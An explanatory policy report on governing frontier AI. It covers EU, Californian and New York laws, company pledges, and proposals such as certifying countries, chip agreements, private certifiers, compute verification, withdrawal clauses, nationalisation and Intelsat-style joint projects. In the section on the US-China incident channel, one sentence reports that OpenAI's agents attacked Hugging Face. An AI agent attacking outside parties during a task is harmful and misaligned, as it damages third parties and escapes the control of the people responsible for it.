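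Some parts of the EU's AI Act have proved more durable than others. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, as planned, even though dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, also on schedule. As far as is publicly known, it has used that power only to send developers requests for information that August. It can impose large fines, but an investigation leading to one would normally take much longer than four months.

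The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as helping to choose job applicants. Some were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and others a year later. Amendments that took effect six days before the first deadline moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Technical standards were late, and companies complained that they could not prepare without them. The amendments also banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.

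### Form, competition and elections

Laws have tended to weaken before they were enacted, and company pledges after they were made. Legislators weakened California's SB 53 before passing it, and agreed to narrow New York's RAISE Act before the governor signed it. Companies had to persuade legislators to make those changes, often in public, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could loosen their own promises without anyone else's approval. Their original promises were therefore sometimes stricter than the laws that followed. For example, SB 53 contains nothing as demanding as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause.

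The executive order falls between the two. It imposed duties that companies could not decline, but a president ended it with a signature. The EU's postponement needed a proposal from the Commission and approval by the European Parliament and the member governments, and it took about eight months. The contrast supports the evidence from older industries that a rule is harder to remove when more people must agree. But SB 53 may also have survived because it requires little of developers, which gives them less reason to spend money on seeking its repeal.

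Developers that keep strict promises worry about competition from other developers, and governments that enforce strict laws worry about competition from other countries. European politicians defended the delays partly as a way to help their companies compete. A law removes the worry about rival developers within its own market, because every large developer there has the same duty, but it doesn't remove the worry about rival countries.

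Elections have so far mattered most for federal policy in the United States. The 2024 election led to the end of Biden's order and to Trump's attempts to override state laws. The White House accord is also closely tied to one president, who signed it and whose officials set its deadlines. A later president could ignore it without revoking anything. Elections can also strengthen rules, and the Democrats' gains in November 2026 have already changed the negotiations over a federal law.

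Three years is too short to show which of these rules will last. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by early December 2026. Eleven months after each began, Biden's order was still in force, Anthropic still promised to pause, and OpenAI's framework did not yet have its clause about rivals. Even a law with a one-in-five chance of repeal each year would have a better than 80% chance of surviving 11 months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have lasted about 16 months, slightly longer than Biden's order did, but for the first 12 the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them.

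## What can states agree on while companies own the developers?

Governments that worry about developers in rival countries pulling ahead need an international arrangement, and they can make one without taking over any company. The table lists four kinds of arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who must consent | How others would check | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| States license their own developers under common standards | Governments and legislatures, including those of the chip-making countries | An international body reviews national regulators or inspects sites | A major power can stay out or leave |
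| Companies agree among themselves | The companies, and in practice competition authorities | Shared auditors or evaluators | Antitrust law, and developers that do not join |
| Private bodies certify developers | A legislature, the certifiers and each developer that opts in | The certifier audits the developer, and a government oversees the certifier | Certifiers need the developers' business |
| Governments reach limited understandings | Heads of government | No public method so far | Vague terms that place no duty on companies |

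### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each government would license its own developers, and the organization would check that the country's laws met a common standard and that its regulator could enforce them. Aviation works similarly, with a UN agency auditing the national regulators that supervise airlines.

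Trager and colleagues sketched a version in which a developer would need one licence as a company and another for each model trained with more than about 10^24 calculations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The two thresholds roughly match, since 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about a month to perform 10^24 calculations. But 10^24 is only a hundredth of California's threshold, so today it would cover many models far behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it.

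Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Under most treaties, punishing a violator takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to someone else. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments that wanted to spare a violator would have to organise to change the rules.

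Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the scheme and rely on trade pressure to bring in the rest. It would not strictly need a treaty. Small countries without expert regulators could ask the organisation to inspect their developers, which might also make the results more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared inspections to the certificate in a lift, which nobody would trust if the building's owner had signed it.

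The import ban would be hard to apply because customs officers cannot easily tell which model wrote the software in a car, and a model can cross a border as a download. The automatic punishment also has a drawback. Trager and colleagues warned that if a key state left, others might drop their own bans in turn, until the agreement became much weaker or collapsed.

The proposal depends on private or at least commercial developers, because a company that wants to sell abroad has a reason to press its own government to get certified, while a military laboratory with no customers does not. Trager and colleagues left out any AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore take a project out of the scheme by moving it into the military.

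### An agency with inspectors, and a chip agreement

Belfield proposed an international agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. National regulation would come first. Developers would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments as well, and might eventually need approval before starting a run. The agency would help governments align these rules and check compliance, at first by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers found. It would later add remote monitoring, and then inspections. The IAEA did not agree its standard terms for full inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after it was founded.

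A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country could not easily avoid this by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years. The agreement would at first need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the main steps in making the chips.

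Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of the general rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger over export controls and American fear of espionage. Such an agency could supervise most of the leading developers but would have no access to DeepSeek or Alibaba. He argued that the chip agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not.

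That offer is less attractive if China no longer wants the chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as the country built its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought that Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If so, Chinese developers still have something to gain from the offer. The incentive is stronger for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips and make none of the most advanced ones. But Belfield expected them to resent a system in which the chipmakers' governments decided who was safe.

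### Agreements between companies

Developers could act sooner than governments, and some already cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their models. All six companies operate worldwide but have their headquarters in the United States.

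Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling for outside evaluators to work inside developers, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Each company can let in evaluators on its own. Coordinating the pace is legally much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing on when to offer customers a better product.

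American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even when the motive is good. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers could argue that a common safety test differs from a ban on bidding, and courts treat technical standards more leniently. A joint promise to delay new models would be much harder to defend.

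European law also protects competition in technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be delaying a technology they considered dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back one that made their product cleaner. But a regulator would have to trust the developers' own account of the danger, and the developers would also profit from moving more slowly and spending less.

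Government involvement can reduce the legal risk. The US Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The defence does not bind European or Chinese authorities, so a worldwide pause would need similar protection elsewhere. American antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down.

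Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even exchanging safety research could put developers in breach of antitrust law, so a government or private body should act as the intermediary. The risk depends on what developers share. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause a problem. A list of newly discovered jailbreaks is more like cyber threat information than a schedule of planned training runs is.

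### Private certifiers

Ball would give the intermediary a larger role. Under his proposal, a legislature would let a government authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could generally not sue the developer for damages.

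Several certifiers would compete with different methods, and the government would oversee them. Ball preferred to certify whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update models every few weeks and a threshold that covers only the frontier today will soon cover small firms. Company certification would also include models that a developer uses internally and never sells, which market rules such as the EU's largely miss.

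A private certifier can work in many countries without their governments giving up authority to a foreign state. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register already inspect ships on behalf of many governments. Protection from lawsuits, the reward for certification, is harder to extend across borders. An American law could protect a developer from lawsuits in American courts but not in German or Brazilian ones, so each country would have to pass its own version. The protection also gives developers little reason to seek certification where victims would probably lose in court anyway.

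The certifiers' independence is a more serious problem. A developer that can choose its certifier may prefer the most lenient one, and the proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete. Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect before 2008, yet they gave top ratings to bundles of risky mortgages while the bundles' issuers were paying them.

A European scandal shows what can go wrong when the certifier and the manufacturer are in different countries. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had approved the company's quality system for years, so the company could sell the implants throughout the EU. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled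 that the law at the time did not generally oblige certifiers to make unannounced visits. An AI developer could similarly deceive a certifier, for instance by submitting a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

National security would limit private certifiers too. The US government would be unlikely to let a Chinese auditor examine OpenAI's newest model, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let an American auditor into DeepSeek. The White House accord, which requires each signatory to hire an outside auditor, has no Chinese signatories.

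### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun with much less. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

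The governments did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. American officials may also have little to report unless a company tells them about an incident first. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California decided that its reporting law did not cover the attack, and no federal law required a report. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have heard about the attack from the victim before Washington heard from OpenAI. The channel would work better if each country required its developers to report such incidents quickly.

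Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour during a regional economic summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments' accounts of what they said about AI differ in scope:

- **The American account** comes from Bessent, who said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed on two points. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
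- **The Chinese account**, from the state news agency Xinhua, is broader and less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted it as saying that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention the military or say that Trump agreed.

The two parts of Bessent's version also differ from each other, because most military decisions are not major operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both governments had already published a clearer commitment in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

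Neither understanding, as reported, binds a company. The Shenzhen understanding covers how armed forces use AI, so it would apply to a model whether the army built it or bought it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow lethal autonomous warfare. Bessent's account could be consistent with the Pentagon's position, since a weapon that chose a single target without human approval might not count as a major military action. The understanding did little to slow the competition. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to chips, and Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead.

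Chatham House, a London think tank, argued before these meetings that an enforceable agreement was politically impossible for both countries, because the United States did not want to constrain its own industry and China could not accept outsiders' access to its models' parameters or training. The understandings fit that view, since they include no inspections. But Chatham House also thought rivalry had stalled talks on global AI governance, and talks between the two most important countries are no longer stalled.

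### Checking a company's computers

To check compliance with the hypothetical rule requiring 90 days' notice of large training runs, inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Belfield thought a register of advanced chips could be based on reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers. Each chip would have a unique ID number, and its last recorded holder would be responsible for it if it disappeared.

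A chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded message. If a chip that should be in Europe is actually in China, its answer arrives late. Even light needs more than 25 milliseconds to travel the roughly 8,000 kilometres between them, far longer than the few microseconds of extra delay that Belfield estimated, so the difference should be easy to detect.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Similar messages can show whether a chip is busy but not what it is working on. That isn't enough to identify a training run, because developers use many of the same chips to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training, and an inspector could later rerun small parts of the training to check that the records matched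 the snapshots. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

Visits could then be limited to checking that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, which would take fewer people than checking them all. If a developer had altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the developer had altered 10%, examining about 30 would give the same chance. But sampling could not reveal a secret data centre full of unregistered chips.

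Employees are more likely to know about such a place. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and the EU extended its whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. International inspectors would need broader protections for the people who report to them. A 2016 American law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention international bodies. The company might therefore sue an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden training run, even if the run broke the agreement. Governments could solve this by naming the inspectorate in their own laws.

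### Trade secrets and warrants

Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI than in most industries. Someone visiting a developer might only need to remember an idea to copy it, whereas copying a chemical plant's process might require a sample. Trager and colleagues dealt with this by leaving inspections to the home regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international organisation. Other governments would see whether the regulator was competent without seeing the company's methods.

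The firewall has a drawback, because the body that writes the standards might also need the secrets. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, every threshold based on the number of calculations would be ten times too high, but the developer's government might not want to reveal why. It could recommend a lower threshold without giving the reason, though rivals might suspect that it only wanted to slow them down. Rivals would also have to trust the developer's home regulator, which would be difficult between the United States and China.

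American constitutional law also limits inspections. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker first. The Court said it had recognised only four industries, including mining and firearms, as so closely regulated that looser limits on inspections applied. A developer could use the same argument to resist a demand for its computing records. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to accept inspections as a condition of a licence, or by providing for warrants, as it did for chemical weapons inspections.

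A trade secret can also be property, which the government must pay for if it takes it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, could be entitled to compensation if the government disclosed its secret data after promising to keep it confidential. An inspection system that leaked a developer's most valuable methods could therefore be expensive for the US government. Verification is still possible despite these rights, but other governments would be wise not to rely on an American promise of access until Congress passes the necessary statute.

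### When a party leaves

An agreement also has to deal with members that violate it or withdraw. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which drew lessons from earlier security agreements, listed how to respond to confirmed violations as one of the unsolved problems for AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined a related problem, lawful withdrawal, for an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train a model.

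Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment. None specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose, and most of the terms described how a dissatisfied member could leave. Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, usually with three to six months' notice. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise its exit.

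A cap on AI needs a way to end, because keeping it after the danger had passed would sacrifice many benefits. Finke recommended a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Members also need a way to leave before then, and under Finke's proposal any of them could do so in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

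Finke based the four-month notice period on an imagined race between members and an outsider. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up, members would need to be released from it before that country's data centre was running, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to respond to a departure. Finke would have omitted the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

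Private ownership affects this plan in ways that Finke partly anticipated. Developers that expected the cap to expire could spend its last year buying chips and preparing data, then start enormous training runs the day it ended. They would also work hard to meet any condition for raising the cap, whether or not the danger had fallen. If the condition were that professional testers could not trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, developers might train their models to pass that test, much as carmakers built cars that did well in the laboratory.

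Companies may remain bound by a treaty's rules after their government leaves the treaty. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, but they cannot repeal a statute. If Congress passed a law requiring developers to give notice of training runs, the duty would continue until Congress changed it, unless the law was written to lapse with the treaty. A president could stop enforcing the law, but companies would have to plan for a later president who could resume enforcement. A government laboratory would have no such law restraining it once the president decided to leave.

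Leaving an agreement would hurt some countries far more than others. A small country that left Belfield's chip agreement would lose its supply of advanced chips. The United States would still have Nvidia and could threaten to cut off anyone who retaliated, although it would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to keep making the best chips. Finke assumed that members could not shut down one another's training, so they would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Members would have a stronger reason to comply if their chips stopped working without regular permission from other members, but no great power has agreed to build its AI industry on chips that a rival could switch off.

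## Would a change of owner widen the options?

All of these arrangements leave the developers with their present owners, but governments could also change who owns them. One state could take over the developers on its territory, several states could build a joint project, or investors around the world could buy the shares. Most such proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost all of people's economically useful work. As far as outsiders can tell, no government runs a frontier developer, alone or with others, so much of the evidence comes from missile, satellite and fighter aircraft programs.

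### A national takeover

If the US government owned every American frontier developer, the president could negotiate over them directly. Today, the president would need either a statute or the agreement of several companies to offer China a six-month halt in training, and the companies might need protection from antitrust law. Under government ownership, the president could order the halt, and could promise foreign inspectors access without arguing with a company's lawyers. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over their own property in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

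However, the 1987 treaty shows that a government can negotiate without owning everything the treaty covers. A private contractor, Hercules, made rocket motors for the American missiles at a plant in Utah. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored its gates for 13 years, while Americans did the same at a Soviet state factory. The US government could agree to this fairly easily because it was the only buyer of those missiles. A frontier developer has millions of other customers and would lose far more from a halt.

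Nationalising one or two developers would not by itself allow the government to promise a halt. If it took over OpenAI and Anthropic but left Google and Meta alone, it would still have to license or ban private training runs. It would need much of the same legislation as it would without nationalisation, as well as the money to buy the companies.

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders made a domestic case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They wanted the government to step in only if investors decided that the two companies would never make enough money. Researchers would then work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with regulated fees. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, but none has produced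 a model that competes with the best American ones.

The condition has not been met, as Anthropic's record share sale showed three months later. The proposal is still relevant to international limits. A public laboratory that set its training budget based on cost and public benefit, as Schneier and Sanders suggested, would have less commercial reason to resist a cap. But if a government took over developers because it feared a foreign rival, that fear would give it a stronger reason to resist.

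Schneier and Sanders propose bringing salaries into line with the civil service and letting dissatisfied employees leave. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. Most US national laboratories can pay more because contractors run them, so a public AI laboratory run by a contractor could avoid some of this problem. If it paid civil service salaries, its researchers might join private developers or move abroad, possibly to countries outside any international agreement.

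A national project could also be very secret. Belfield described how the US government hid the cost of the Manhattan Project from Congress and even the vice president. He expected a national AI project to be the most secure against theft, because a government can impose strict vetting and guard its sites. But he also thought it would alarm other states more than a company would, and that they might respond by racing or threatening force. A government with the only powerful models could also use them against its opponents at home.

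In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether combining Western development would do more good than harm. They guessed that it would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also saw some advantages, since thieves would have fewer targets and Western developers would stop racing one another. A faster American project might get so far ahead that China saw no point in racing, or it might persuade China to spend more on catching up.

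A takeover would therefore make it easier for two leaders to agree on a halt or a limit, but harder for either to tell whether the other was cheating. It would also weaken arrangements that reward developers with access to foreign markets, because a military laboratory has little to sell.

### Compensation and foreign shareholders

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, for private property it takes. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Belfield expected nationalisation to cost trillions, and thought that taking the companies without paying the market price would meet strong legal and political opposition. The price would be lowest if investors thought the technology had failed, but security officials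 would most want to control it when the price was highest.

Foreign shareholders have the same constitutional protection. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed a Russian shipping company to claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the US government had taken over during the First World War, even though the United States did not then recognise the Soviet government.

Some foreign shareholders could also use an investment treaty, in which states promise to protect one another's investors. These treaties typically allow a government to take foreign-owned property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and in return for prompt payment. Most let the investor take the state to international arbitration instead of relying on that state's courts.

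A shareholder's nationality can determine whether it has this right. The US trade agreement with Singapore provides for arbitration, so the Singaporean investors GIC and Temasek could probably bring claims over their shares in Anthropic. The United States has no such agreement with Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, so their funds would have to rely on American courts and diplomacy. The exception would be if they had invested through a company in a country with a suitable treaty.

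The agreement with Singapore also lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. American lawyers would certainly cite this clause, and it might defeat a claim. Other treaties give states less freedom. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that would have given satellite frequencies to Devas, a company with foreign shareholders, partly because India's armed forces needed the frequencies. An arbitral tribunal decided in 2016 that security justified taking about 60% of them, but that India had unlawfully expropriated the rest.

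Investment treaties are a bigger obstacle to nationalising an AI company than to setting a common limit on AI. Under recent American treaties, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare count as expropriation only in rare circumstances. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case in 2016 over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets, although the rules reduced the value of its brands. A cap on training that covered every developer would be easier to defend than the seizure of one company. When a state does seize a company, tribunals usually award compensation and let the state keep the company, so these treaties make nationalisation more expensive but rarely prevent it.

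### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

States have jointly owned a commercial technology before. In summer 1960 AT&T told American regulators that it wanted to build a satellite telephone system, which would mostly have linked the United States with Europe. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain that the US government preferred an international system because it wanted to reach poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and did not want AT&T to have a monopoly or conduct its own diplomacy.

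In 1962 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. Telephone companies and the public each got half the shares, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own the satellites. COMSAT managed the system and represented the United States, so a private company cast the largest vote in an organisation that governments had created.

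Votes depended on how much each member expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members together could never hold more than 17%, and the agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days so that the Europeans could not block the project indefinitely. Members settled most matters unanimously.

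Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Members earned a return on their investment, had free access to the technical information and could own their ground stations. Private companies built the satellites under competitive contracts.

The United States had obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40% and gave every country an equal vote in an assembly. COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements also made it easier for countries to set up regional satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to prevent.

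Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It began to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to do the same in poor countries, where customers had few alternatives. The end of the Cold War also reduced American interest in Intelsat. The members privatised it in 2001, leaving a small intergovernmental body to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries. The company went bankrupt in 2020, and a competitor, SES, bought it in 2025.

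MacAskill and Hadshar drew encouraging lessons from the early years. The United States could have built a system alone but chose to work with partners because they helped it achieve its political aims. It went from a domestic law to a signed international agreement in only two years by negotiating with a few allies and postponing the hardest questions. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledged that AI has greater military value than communications satellites, and that governments were much more involved in satellite technology from the beginning than in AI.

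Intelsat is better evidence that states can build something together than that they can restrain themselves. Its members joined to get a service they wanted, and none had to shut down a valuable satellite business to do so. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but this did little harm because the system remained small. A rival AI project outside the agreement could do much more harm and would be harder to detect than a satellite.

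### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill later based a detailed but tentative design on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The design has nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He left Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances that China would join later.

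The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

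MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the second condition. This matters because if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 67.5% of the votes. It could then also make major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted the non-voting shares or required the other founders' consent.

The other founders would have some physical protection. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could turn the data centres off. Each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and decrypting it would take six of them. MacAskill would include this last measure only if engineers could make it work. A government with soldiers at its own data centres might be able to disable the switches.

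Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 calculations outside the project without its approval. Other countries that accepted the same limit would get cheap access to its models and a share of the profits, and those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop models, which the project would own. The companies could keep their shareholders. But a company without the contract would lose its right to build the most capable models, and its investors would probably demand compensation or fight the plan in court.

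### CERN, allies and middle powers

CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded near Geneva in 1954, gives its members more equal power than Intelsat did. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote in the governing council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

Belfield accepted the comparison with CERN on cost. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, and frontier training has followed a similar path. But he thought a project that included both the United States and China was neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has much greater military value than particle physics and the risk of espionage would be high. A frontier AI project that shared its models as openly as CERN can share its results would give away the abilities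 its members wanted to control.

Belfield preferred a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft, and allied governments share the cost. Countries that pay more get more of the technology, better chances of contracts and earlier deliveries. He ranked this option against a private and a national project:

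| Quality | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements and do not show how large the differences are. Feasibility also matters more than its single row suggests, because a partnership has none of the other advantages if nobody can set it up. His argument from cost has weakened since 2024, when he thought the largest computing clusters might be too expensive for nearly all companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together announced or raised about $190 billion from investors.

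The F-35 programme also shows how little protection a junior partner has. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft's development, and its companies made parts. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and did not deliver the aircraft it had ordered. Allies in an AI partnership would want stronger guarantees, and those that control parts of the chip supply chain have more leverage to demand them than Turkey had.

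Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposed a project without the United States or China, for countries that have plenty of researchers and some computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They argued that these countries must otherwise depend on foreign models, which another government can withdraw, or avoid those models and fall behind. The American restriction on Fable 5 the following summer made the risk of withdrawal more concrete. The project would put a few main research sites in member countries, share costs and licences, and give appointed managers enough freedom to act quickly.

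The plan would start far behind the United States and China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European centres with at least 100,000 chips each would narrow the gap. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged that the project would need American-designed chips, so the United States could slow it by refusing export licences.

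They were more optimistic about the supply of researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes Europeans and Canadians who already work for American companies, whom a project would still have to persuade to return.

A middle-power project would affect negotiations even if it never fully caught up. Its members would have something to offer in return for a say over American and Chinese models. MacAskill listed the threat of such a project among the ways allies could persuade the United States to share control. But a successful project would also be another competitor, and a limit on frontier training would need its agreement too.

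### Shares for investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that existing AI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including those in rival states. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He thought this would be quicker to arrange than a treaty organisation because it relies on company law and property rights that investors already trust.

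Bostrom discusses two versions without choosing between them. In one, a single American corporation would lead development. The government could help it buy its competitors, protect it from antitrust law and make it harder for others to obtain chips. With no rival close behind, the corporation could slow down to work on safety. The other version keeps several competing companies, as now, so each would have less power but would find it harder to slow down.

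Bostrom also suggested separating profits from votes. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules for responsible AI. This would give investors a reason to want their government to accept the rules. The company's charter would need to cover countries that later withdrew from them, since taking back their citizens' votes would be a form of the expropriation he wanted to prevent.

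His protections against seizure begin with public promises by political leaders and could extend to treaties. One Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law, but it can make the change expensive. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks after Congress changed the rules the banks depended on. A developer could also put data centres and copies of its models in several countries, as oil companies spread their assets to reduce political risk. This would make seizure less rewarding, but it would also create more sites for thieves to attack and for inspectors to visit.

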